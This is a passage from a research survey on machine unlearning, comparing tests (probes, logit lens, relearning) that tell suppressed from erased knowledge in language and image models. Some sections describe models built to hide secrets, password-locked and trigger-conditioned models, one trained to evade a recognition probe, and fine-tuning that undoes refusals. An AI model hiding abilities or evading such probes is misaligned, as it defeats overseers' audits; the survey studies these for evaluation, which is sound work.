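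A forgotten clause can return even when the retraining data doesn't include it. The weights moved in a much more orderly way than random drift, which could in principle also undo a very small change. After task-vector unlearning, 96% to 100% of the movement during retraining on unrelated clauses was along the line back to the original weights. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the clauses share parts of their encoding, so improving the remaining ones also restores the forgotten one. When they used formulas whose clauses do share variables, the clause returned more often after gradient ascent, in 83% of runs. They have not shown that the same happens in language models, where a fact isn't stored in a neat group of four weights.

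### Forgotten classes in image classifiers

Two other 2026 studies locate the effect of unlearning near the output, but both concern image classifiers that forget a whole category, such as birds. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) studied convolutional networks and vision transformers. They froze each unlearned network, trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer with labeled images of every class, and measured accuracy on the forgotten class. The table shows results for a convolutional network that unlearned one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

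| Accuracy on the forgotten class (%) | Network's own output | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| Unlearned by diverging from the original (SCRUB) | 0.0 | 74.8 |
| Unlearned with gradient difference | 0.0 | 67.1 |
| Never taught the class | 0.0 | 77.4 |

The network in the last row never saw the class but still separates it well, because features learned from other animals and vehicles transfer to new ones. With 100 classes, this never-taught network did better than the original (85.2% against 75.0%). A high score for the new classifier is therefore evidence of residue only if it exceeds the never-taught network's score. By this measure, random labels leave an excess of 15 points, while gradient difference and SCRUB leave none. Gao and colleagues point out that never-taught networks do well too, but still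 treat a lower score as better unlearning.

Gao and colleagues have stronger evidence about the last layer. In the original network, the output weights for each class point toward the average features of that class. After unlearning, the weights for the retained classes still did, but those for the forgotten class had turned away. Gao and colleagues also proved that, if every image of a class has the same features and those features stay fixed, gradient difference reverses the forgotten class's weights, so its images score lowest for their own class. When they let unlearning change only the output weights, most methods still reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to nearly zero. The hidden layers in that experiment were identical to the original's, so unlearning can look perfect at the output without changing anything inside the network.

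*Suppression or Deletion* tested 12 unlearning methods on a 12-layer vision transformer. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to the forgotten class, then pushed those features in the unlearned model toward, and well past, their values in the original model. If the model recognized the class again, they counted it as suppressed rather than deleted. After unlearning with random labels, accuracy on birds went from 0% to 100%, whichever of layers 8 to 10 they changed. For gas pumps, in a harder set of photographs, accuracy depended on the layer, reaching 4% after a change at layer 8 and nearly 100% after one at layer 10.

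This method inserts values from a model that knows the class, so it supplies the missing information itself. The problem shows in the study's own reference, a model retrained without any birds, which went from 0% to between 96% and 100%. The researchers attribute this to its pretraining on a much larger set of images. That is plausible, but it means the reference wasn't truly untaught and can't show what the test gives when nothing is left. The method that resets whole layers stayed at 0% everywhere, which the researchers count as deletion, but it could also mean that the reset layers no longer respond to the inserted features.

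Forgetting a class is a poor analogy for forgetting a fact. A network can tell birds from trucks without having been taught the word "bird", but a language model can learn an invented author's birthplace only from its training text.

### Methods that target the representation

If output-level training leaves answers in the middle layers, the obvious remedy is to change those layers. Kim and colleagues' method, also called TULIP, uses the logit lens to find the layer from which each token to be forgotten remains the top prediction. It then trains the hidden state at that layer to be perpendicular to the token's row of the unembedding matrix. On TOFU, they measured forgetting by statistically comparing the model with the never-taught reference. A p-value near 0 means that the two models' outputs clearly differ.

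| Forget quality (p-value), 10% of authors forgotten | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| TULIP | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

TULIP does much better than the older methods, though less so on the 3-billion-parameter model. But the comparison uses outputs, and a high p-value means only that the test found no difference. The training objective also removes exactly what the logit lens can detect, so a model could meet the objective while still writing the answer to a coordinate that the unembedding doesn't use.

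The same objection applies to *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026). After unlearning at a chosen layer, the logit lens showed a probability near zero for the target concepts throughout the network. The study concludes that the knowledge has left "the model's computation path". Knowledge that was bypassed rather than erased would also have left that path, and a logit lens can't distinguish the two.

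Reisizadeh and colleagues went further and trained against their own decoders. Their method, PARS, repeatedly trains decoders to recover the forgotten text from several layers, then changes the model so that even the best decoder does badly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell\in P}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{decoder}}^{(\ell)}.$$

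Here $P$ is the set of layers with decoders, and each decoder's loss is large when it fails. PARS lowered the TOFU score to 13.0, compared with 15.6 for the best existing method, though after brief retraining it ended level with NPO at 20.4. On a measure of how familiar a text is to the model, the forgotten material scored −104.6 with PARS and between −1.8 and −6.3 with all the other models. A model never trained on the material would be unlikely to give it such a low score, so the extreme score is itself a trace of the unlearning. Song and colleagues found a more general danger in training against a test. When they trained models to lower their own audit score, the score fell but retraining brought back more of the knowledge.

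In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried to erase everything a model associates with a person. For each of 11 musicians, they computed a "signature", the difference between the model's average MLP activations on prompts about that musician and on prompts about others. A temporary component weakened the signature in the hidden state whenever it was unusually strong. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights to reproduce the resulting behavior without the component.

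They report how often the model's answers still named the person. They also divide the probability of words associated with the person, over the first ten tokens of an answer, by its value before unlearning. They treat a ratio below 1 as weakening of the representation and a ratio above 1 as mere obfuscation.

| Model | Answers that name the person (%) | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 0.5 | 0.05 |
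| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3B | 0.0 | 3.06 |
| Llama 8B | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.4 | 1.46 |
| Qwen 8B | 3.3 | 11.03 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6 | 15.39 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.0 | 6.19 |

The method succeeded on five of the ten models. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that larger models unlearn more reliably, and no model above 8 billion parameters failed. Size doesn't fully explain the results, though, since the 3-billion-parameter Mistral succeeded where the Llama of that size failed, and Qwen did worse at 8 billion than at 3 billion. The results also depend on fine details. In Llama 8B, the average ratio rose from 0.06 to about 6 when the researchers changed how readily the temporary component acts in one direction, and to about 10 when they changed it in the other.

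This ratio is calculated from output probabilities, and part of the training directly penalizes the person's name, yet they treat the ratio as a sign of what is happening inside the model. The probabilities can also be tiny. In one run on Llama 8B, a ratio of 10 corresponded to a probability of about 0.0001, so the ratio makes the exceptions look more dramatic than they are.

Questions that refer to the person indirectly, for example by an alias or a description, provide better evidence. Llama 8B's answers revealed something about the person on 63.9% of these questions before unlearning and 20.2% afterward, whereas the four other methods left the rate between 54% and 75%. So the effect goes well beyond avoiding a name. Hidden states on prompts about the people targeted for unlearning also moved 5.9 times as far as those on ordinary prompts, but their average cosine distance from the originals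 was only 0.04. Mahmood and colleagues call this attenuation and do not claim irreversible deletion. The attenuation also affected knowledge of some musicians that the model was supposed to retain.

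## Tests that separate a hidden answer from a missing one

In most studies of unlearned models, nobody knows what the models still contain, so nobody can check whether the tests give the right result. Several researchers have therefore built models whose contents they know. Some trained a model to keep a secret, and others altered only a model's later layers, so the facts in the earlier layers had to remain. A test can certify erasure only if it can distinguish such a model from one that never learned the answer.

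### What counts as erased

Erasure, in the sense used so far, means that no test can distinguish a model from a never-taught reference. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state this standard formally and argue that nothing weaker deserves the name "machine unlearning". If $D$ is the training data and $F$ is the part to forget, exact unlearning requires

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)\big) = \mathcal{L}\big(\Theta_{D\setminus F}\big),$$

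where $\Theta_S$ is a model trained on the data $S$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution of its weights. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data don't end up identical. An approximate version allows a small distance between the two sides, and that distance may concern the weights or only the behavior.

A model can meet a standard that concerns only behavior and still keep what it learned. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs hardly differed. When they taught both models Korean afterward, the bilingual one learned it much faster.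 A third model, which copied the same outputs from random starting weights, had no such advantage. The difference must have come from something the bilingual model's weights had kept.

Other definitions need no reference model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, let $Y$ be the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and require that the two share no information:

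$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

Suppose a model has been trained to unlearn that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the fact is gone, the model's weights should differ only by chance from what they would have been if the year had been 1949. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a much weaker criterion, which counts an answer as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights.

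| Standard | The answer is erased if | A model that passes but differs from one never taught |
|---|---|---|
| Output failure | the model no longer gives it | one whose late layers cancel the answer |
| No recovery by prompting | no prompt, password or trigger brings it back | one that gives it again after a little retraining |
| No information in the weights | a different answer would have left the same weights | one that unlearning has damaged in other ways |
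| Never-taught reference | the model matches one trained without it | none |

A reference model that was never taught a fact can sometimes still answer well, because some facts follow from the content or style of the training data that remains. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found this in TOFU. The reference model had never seen the forgotten authors, yet its loss on questions about them was about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 on new questions that no part of the training covered. (Loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer, and each additional nat makes that answer about 2.7 times less likely.) The reference model would therefore fail a test that required complete ignorance.

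The never-taught reference also varies each time it is rebuilt. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt references for several small open models, the loss on individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 nats (a factor of about 2.5 in probability) in the typical model family, and by up to 2.92 nats in the noisiest. A difference smaller than 0.93 nats is therefore poor evidence of leftover knowledge. Yang and Yeung first set absolute limits on damage to the retained facts and on other changes, but even the never-taught reference met all of them in only 1 of 45 cases, because the limits required more accurate recall than the models had ever had.

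### Lenses on planted secrets

The logit lens is easiest to judge when the researcher has planted the answer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version had its own secret word, which it hinted at but never said. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. It almost certainly did, because a second language model that saw only the hints guessed the word in at least one of ten attempts for 95% of the versions.

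The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 and averaged each token's probability over the whole response, leaving out words the model had written. For 35% of the versions, the secret ranked first in at least one of ten responses, and for 75% it ranked in the top five at least once. Across individual responses, it ranked first in only 16.5% and in the top five in 35%. These rates probably overstate how well the method works, since the researchers picked layer 32 after noticing that the known secrets often showed up there. A lens can evidently miss a word that the model is using to write its hints.

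A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), corrected a flaw in an earlier version of the experiment. Training only on the secret had biased the model's activations toward it, which made the lens look unrealistically effective. The researchers therefore mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat data. They also added models that hide the user's gender or an encoded instruction. On ordinary prompts, tokens read from the hidden states still helped a small auditing model guess the secrets in most settings. Tokens read from the original model, before it had learned any secret, helped only with the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode.

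The lens did worse when someone asked for the secret directly, especially in the secret-word models. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without retrieving the word. This is a clear case of bypass, because the weights contain the answer.

### Models built to hide or lack a fact

*Compared to What?*, by Arsalan Kaleem, is the most systematic check of these tests so far. It compares models that know a set of facts, never learned them, or hide them. The facts are the birthplaces of 156 invented people, drawn from 12 cities whose names are single tokens. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birthplaces of 108 of these people, then tried to make the models forget 48 of those 108. The remaining 48 people, whom no model learned about, served as controls.

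The never-taught reference models had the same training without the 48 people to be forgotten. To build the suppressed models, Kaleem applied NPO to the later layers only and froze everything below them. The residual stream up to the frozen boundary is identical to that of the model that knows the facts, so the facts are still encoded there regardless of what the suppressed model outputs. Kaleem compared all models at the first point in training where they gave the forgotten city at most 15% of the time without too much damage to other abilities.

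Each test gives every forgotten person a score, and AUROC measures how well that score separates a given model from the never-taught reference. Scores based on answers barely separated the suppressed models from the reference (0.52 to 0.55), and paraphrasing the questions hardly helped (0.51 to 0.58). The internal tests separated them much better.

| AUROC against the never-taught reference | Suppressed models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
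|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

(The GPT-2 probe range for NPO covers every layer tested. In the relearning test, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half.)

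The tests give conflicting results for the ordinary unlearning methods, which could change every layer or, in RMU's case, a few chosen ones. On Qwen3, probes identified the forgotten city no more accurately in the RMU model than in the reference (about 10% in both). Yet retraining restored the facts to the RMU model much faster than it taught them to a model that never had them. Kaleem reports the same conflict for NPO on both models. The lens results resemble those of the audit by Song and colleagues in the previous section, where the forgotten names remained readable at intermediate layers after RMU but mostly not after NPO.

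The disagreement between the probe and the relearning test is convincing for RMU but less so for NPO on Qwen3, where the two tests have almost the same AUROC. Kaleem reads the probe result as absence and the relearning result as presence because of a rescaled measure, on which 0 is the reference model never taught the facts and 1 is the model with the facts intact. On that scale, NPO scores 0.01 to 0.11 with a probe at layer 21 and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. But the model at 1 already answers nearly every question correctly, so it has little to gain from retraining and is a poor reference for the relearning score. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale can be unstable. The relearning test also used only one never-taught model, so we can't tell how much the result varies by chance. NPO probably left something behind, but it's hard to say how much.

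Bypass would explain the general pattern, because probes and lenses read activations, whereas relearning also depends on weights that the current prompt may not trigger. Kaleem suggests that the weights stay close to the ones that encoded the facts, even after the residual stream no longer carries a linear trace of those facts.

However, the suppressed models in the calibration are all examples of late suppression, so the check doesn't show that a probe can detect bypass, and the RMU result suggests that it can't. The models are also small (124 million and 596 million parameters), and every fact is a single token that fine-tuning added shortly before. Facts from pretraining may behave quite differently, as the relearning experiments below suggest.

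### Answers less likely than ignorance would make them

The test that flagged every unlearned model in Kaleem's study was one of the simplest. It compares the probability that the unlearned model gives the correct city with the probability that the never-taught reference model gives it.

| Average log-probability of the correct city (nats) | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Never-taught reference | −9.0 | −11.4 |
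| Suppressed models | −28 and −46 | about −70 |
| NPO | −33 and −36 | −35 to −57 |
| RMU | – | −19 |

(RMU never made GPT-2 forget enough to be comparable.)

A model that assigned equal probability to 12 cities would give each a log-probability of −2.5 nats. The reference gives the true city −9.0, presumably because fine-tuning on the other people trained it to name a city with confidence, and it usually names the wrong one. But nothing in its training singles out the true city as especially unlikely. The unlearned models do single it out, and even RMU, the mildest case, makes it more than 2,000 times less likely than the reference does.

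Part of the drop is general damage. NPO also lowered the correct city's score by 10 to 17 nats for the people no model had learned about. For the forgotten people, the drop was larger by another 8 to 10 nats on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. With RMU on Qwen3, 6.7 of the 7.8 nats were specific to the forgotten people.

Gradient ascent and NPO would be expected to over-suppress the answer in this way, since neither objective stops at the probability that a model without the fact would give. The resulting model differs measurably from one never taught the fact, so it fails the strict standard of erasure. It also fails Deeb and Roger's standard, because the city that becomes so improbable depends on the true answer. If the true city ends up as the least likely of the twelve, anyone with the list could find it by looking for the lowest probability. For a similar reason, Samanta and colleagues recommend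 measuring the size of an output separately from how well it still distinguishes one case from another.

This doesn't mean that the model could be made to say the city again, and a normal probability wouldn't prove erasure either. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answers that were supposed to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, this happened to bring the answers near the reference's level, and the altered model passed every output-based test though it still knew the facts.

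Kaleem cites another of Yang and Yeung's results as over-suppression, but it shows leftover knowledge. In models that seemed adequately unlearned on the exact phrasings used in training, the loss for the forgotten facts on new paraphrases was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level. This makes the right answers about 17 times more likely than they would be in a model that had never learned the facts. The two studies do agree elsewhere, since Yang and Yeung also found that gradient ascent and NPO push the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference model's.

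### The recognition probe

Dingeto's study comes to a conclusion that seems to contradict Kaleem's. Its method borrows from a technique for questioning suspects, in which the examiner presents the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. Here the "suspect" is a model answering multiple-choice questions. Let $x_j$ be the hidden state at the last token of option $j$, and $c$ the correct option out of $k$. From a set of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto computes

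$$w = \text{average of}\;\Big(x_c - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq c} x_j\Big),$$

the average difference between the correct option and its decoys. On a new question, the option whose hidden state points furthest along $w$ counts as the one the model recognizes. With four options, chance is 0.25. The fairer comparison is the score on questions the model doesn't know.

| Model | Recognition | On unknown questions |
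|---|---|---|
| Told to deceive (eight models) | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B after RMU | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RMU | 0.36 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after NPO | 0.38 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 0.46 (0.91 before) | – |
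| Zephyr-7B after NPO | 0.51 (0.91 before) | – |

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to give a weak model's answers unless the prompt contains a password, in which case they give a strong model's answers. These models are built to retain the better answers, so they provide a fair test of whether a probe can find answers that a model doesn't output. Circuit-breaking trains a model to shift the hidden states behind unwanted answers away from their usual values.

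The probe clearly measures something the model uses. Adding $w$ at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Recognition was weaker (0.63) in a model trained to imitate a less capable one, a setup that may be closer to how a model would hide an ability in practice. In Gemma-2-9B, recognition peaked in the middle layers and fell back toward the unknown level near the output. Dingeto measured this at the options' own tokens, and other positions may already have picked up the information by the late layers. The decline is therefore weak evidence about what happens to the answer, even though it looks like late suppression.

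Dingeto concludes that the same probe separates hiding from erasure, since recognition survives every kind of concealment and largely disappears after unlearning. Part of the conflict with Kaleem comes from how erasure is defined. Dingeto calls an answer erased if it can't be recovered at inference time, and accepts that light retraining may bring some of it back. Kaleem found this combination in the RMU model, where the probe detected nothing and the facts returned quickly. If erasure means leaving a model as if it had never been taught the facts, the RMU model hasn't erased anything. Dingeto's result is still valid under that standard, but only as a finding about the activations on the tested prompts.

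The remaining conflict is about evidence. By Dingeto's own criterion, RMU counts as erasure only if prompts can't recover the answers. But Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people recovered hazardous knowledge from RMU models with hand-written jailbreaks, although linear probes on such models did badly. So a probe can fail on an RMU model even when a prompt can still recover the answers. Dingeto also acknowledges that the probe can't distinguish an erased answer from one the model never knew.

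The drop in recognition after unlearning isn't always complete or limited to the target subject. Recognition in the Zephyr models stayed well above chance, especially after NPO. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity in Gemma-2-9B, recognition fell to 0.34 in cybersecurity, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Some of what looks like erasure may be general damage to the hidden states.

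### Relearning part of the facts

Relearning tests don't depend on activations. If a model is retrained on all the forgotten facts, it's hard to tell how much it remembered and how much it learned again. Deeb and Roger instead split the forgotten facts at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$, retrain the unlearned model on $T$ only, and test it on $V$. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing those in $T$ doesn't help the model guess those in $V$. If accuracy on $V$ still rises, retraining can't have supplied the answers and must have undone a general tendency to withhold them.

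They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, and computed

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Guessing can't account for rates this high, though it does inflate low ones, because the ratio doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 38%.

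The result was different for facts added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of randomly named people, then unlearned them. After unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen these people reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so little may have been left to recover. After RMU, the recovery rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is therefore easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, including TOFU and Kaleem's birthplaces, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

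They also checked the test on a model that had to still contain the facts after unlearning, two years before Kaleem used the same idea. They taught it the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on $T$ quickly restored it to 83%. So the test works when the facts are hidden in one place and in one way. It could fail if a method hid each fact separately, because uncovering one fact would not uncover the others. A low recovery rate is therefore weaker evidence that the facts are gone than a high rate is that they were hidden.

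The result of a retraining test also depends on the text used. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used three unlearning methods to make a model forget the full names of some TOFU authors, then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. One set was about other facts on the same authors, such as their birthplaces, and the other was about the full names of different authors. The second set brought back more of the forgotten names with all three methods, and in one case the first brought back none. Someone who retrained only on the first set might have concluded that the names were gone. The researchers also found that recovery rises and falls during retraining, so a single measurement at the end can miss it.

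Fast relearning doesn't always mean that specific answers survived. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German and then switched them entirely to French. When later retrained on German, these models learned it faster than models trained first on English or only on French. Replacing their earliest layers with those of a model never exposed to German removed most of the advantage. Those layers probably retained a way of processing German sounds, which helps with relearning but isn't a stored sentence. The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues may have the same explanation. Deeb and Roger's split into $T$ and $V$ is a more specific test, because a general ability to learn birth years wouldn't tell a model when a particular person was born.

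### Probes below chance

A probe that performs at chance on a yes-or-no question tells the researcher nothing. One that is always wrong tells them everything, because reversing its answers makes it always right. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, came across this case when they trained Pythia-70M to forget passages it had memorized. Their method shrinks the difference between memorized and paraphrased passages along the direction a probe relies on. A fresh probe at the last layer then classified every held-out passage wrongly, for a raw accuracy of 0.000. Someone who expected erasure to lower accuracy would have called this a complete success. Rupa and Andy therefore report

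$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \max(\text{accuracy},\; 1 - \text{accuracy}),$$

which is 1.000 here.

The correction needs its own baseline because it turns accuracies below chance into accuracies above chance. Even a useless probe will score above 0.5, and it can score far above that when there are few examples. Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels at random and took the best corrected accuracy over five layers. In 5% of the shuffles, it was 0.929 or higher. The base model scored 0.929 at the last layer, as did most of the published unlearning methods they tried, so these numbers alone are weak evidence that anything remained.

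Accuracy below chance can also occur when no usable information is left. Suppose one group has the values 1 and −1 and another has 2 and −2, so both average zero. If the 1 is held out, the first group's remaining average is −1 and the second group's is still 0, so a classifier that picks the nearer average puts the 1 in the wrong group. It makes the same mistake with each of the other three values, so its accuracy is zero. Making the two averages equal causes these errors, because holding out a value then moves its own group's average farther from it than the other group's.

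This probably explains a curious number in Kaleem's study. Kaleem used LEACE, a method of concept erasure, as an example of known removal. *LEACE* (2023) introduced it as a formula that needs no training. It changes hidden states as little as possible while removing all covariance between them and a chosen label:

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states, $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, and $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with the label. After the erasure, every group has the same average, and no linear classifier can do better on those data than one that ignores the hidden state. When Kaleem erased the birth cities this way, probe accuracy fell to 0.0, below the 8.3% expected from guessing among 12 cities. The zero is more likely an artifact of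 the testing method than a sign of surviving knowledge, because the erasure had equalized the averages on the same people who were later used as test cases. The same effect may have contributed to Rupa and Andy's result, because their training also evens out two groups.

LEACE makes the groups' average hidden states equal, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still distinguish groups with equal averages, as measured by AUROC. Suppose one group has nine values of 1 and one of −9, and every value in the other group is 0. Both groups average zero, but a random member of the first is higher than a random member of the second 90% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.9. LEACE also edits the hidden states without changing the weights that produced them, so in a language model it can be used to calibrate probes but not to make the model forget.

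Kaleem had previously judged unlearning by distance, requiring hidden states for forgotten people to move at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. LEACE failed this test at every layer of GPT-2, with ratios of 1.08 to 1.40, although it had removed all the linear information. In Qwen3, a suppressed model passed even though its first 27 layers were unchanged. The distance a hidden state moves is evidently a poor guide to the information it has lost.

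### Models trained to pass the test

Probes are most reliable when nobody has trained the model to evade them. Dingeto trained a version of Gemma-2-9B to answer correctly when a trigger was present and, when it was absent, to answer wrongly and keep the recognition probe from working. As evading the probe received more weight in training, recognition without the trigger fell from 0.77 to 0.68 and then to 0.34, about the level of unknown questions (0.31). The model still answered 71% of questions correctly with the trigger. With even more weight on evasion, its accuracy with the trigger collapsed.

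Switching to a different probe didn't help. A stronger linear probe, a method that needs no labels and a nonlinear probe over several layers all scored between 0.30 and 0.35 without the trigger, and between 0.79 and 0.85 with it. Dingeto had earlier reported that a probe fitted before the evasion training could still find the answer afterward, but retracted the claim when the probe's accuracy dropped from 0.681 to 0.367 on questions it hadn't been fitted on.

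Without the trigger, the model answered only 11% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For it to avoid the correct option that consistently, some part of the network must still distinguish that option from the others. If the model had answered at random, its accuracy would not have provided this evidence.

Training a student model to copy a harmless teacher can produce the reverse result, in which the outputs look right but the hidden states don't. Rupa and Andy took a small model that had memorized nine short secrets and trained it to imitate one that had never seen them. The student's probability of reciting a secret fell to 0.000026, and its predictions on other text were about as good as the teacher's. But a probe still detected the secrets in the student's hidden states with a score of 0.922, compared with 0.661 for the teacher. A model that passes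 a test of its outputs may therefore fail a test of its hidden states, and vice versa. The table sets out how each test can mislead.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and paraphrases | that the model still gives the answer | whether a withheld answer is hidden or missing | Kaleem's suppressed models look almost like never-taught ones |
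| Probability of the answer, against a never-taught reference | over-suppression or leftover knowledge | that the fact is gone when the probability is normal | a fixed penalty on the answer passed all output tests in 12 of 45 cases |
| Logit lens | that an intermediate layer favors the answer | absence, or bypass as opposed to erasure | the lens missed planted secret words in most responses |
| Linear probe | that hidden states carry information about the answer | that the weights can no longer produce it | it found nothing after RMU, but the facts returned quickly |
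| Recognition probe | which option the model recognizes while it answers wrongly | erased as opposed to never known | a model trained to evade it scored at the unknown level |
| Relearning on part of the facts | that retraining restores facts it didn't contain | erasure, when nothing returns | the result depends on the retraining text, and facts hidden one by one could escape it |

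## Whether masking explains how easily fine-tuning and pruning undo safety training

A chat model's refusals often don't survive further training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of a set of harmful requests at first, and to 87.9% after six training updates on harmful examples. Training on harmless material can weaken refusals too. Masking offers a natural explanation:

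1. Safety training leaves most of the weights that produced the old answers intact.
2. A much smaller change to the model keeps those answers from appearing.
3. Further training, or pruning (setting some weights to zero), only has to disable that smaller change.
4. The old answers should therefore come back with less training than a model that never had them would need to learn them.

The reactivation of toxicity in GPT-2 supports the first claim for one narrow behavior, and studies of unlearning support it for many facts. The other claims need separate evidence, because a behavior or fact can return quickly for other reasons.

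### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) make the best-known form of this argument in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small transformers to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a. A model could then get the right answer by counting a, which it could already do, and adding 1. The researchers call this kind of small addition to an intact ability a wrapper.

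After fine-tuning, a linear probe could still recover the count of a's in most versions, at about the same layers as before. Where fine-tuning had made only small weight updates, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old skill and spoiled the new one. Deleting so few neurons could hardly have created a counting procedure, so the old one must have survived fine-tuning.

The reduction in training was less dramatic. If the model had often practiced counting b during pretraining, it relearned to count a within about 100 to 1,000 updates. The wrappers were clearest when the model had rarely practiced counting b. A few deletions could remove a wrapper in that case, but relearning to count a still took about 3,000 updates, only a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had only ever learned to count b.

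The same study used small language models trained on children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned these models in several ways to stop writing stories with a twist. For comparison, they pretrained another model without any such stories. When the fine-tuning updates were small, no method removed much of the information about twists that probes could find across the layers. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists.

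| Stories with a twist (%) | Before retraining | After 30 updates | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught reference | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |
| Fine-tuned, one version | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Fine-tuned, another version | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| All six fine-tuned versions | 12–69 | 44–88 | 50–81 | 75–94 |

The two versions shown separately allow the fairest comparison, because they started level with the reference before pulling ahead. But nearly every percentage is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each came from only 16 stories, so the lead after 30 updates may be two to four stories. The training loss is stronger evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 updates to a value the reference never reached.

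### What safety fine-tuning adds

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied an artificial version of safety training. Each input combined an operation with the material it acts on, and only some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" is not. The researchers trained the model to give an empty response to unsafe combinations, then examined the change in the first weight matrix of an MLP block, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$.

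This change responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and it wrote mostly in directions that the original matrix didn't use. In an invented example with two coordinates, let the second coordinate of the input measure how unsafe it is, and let

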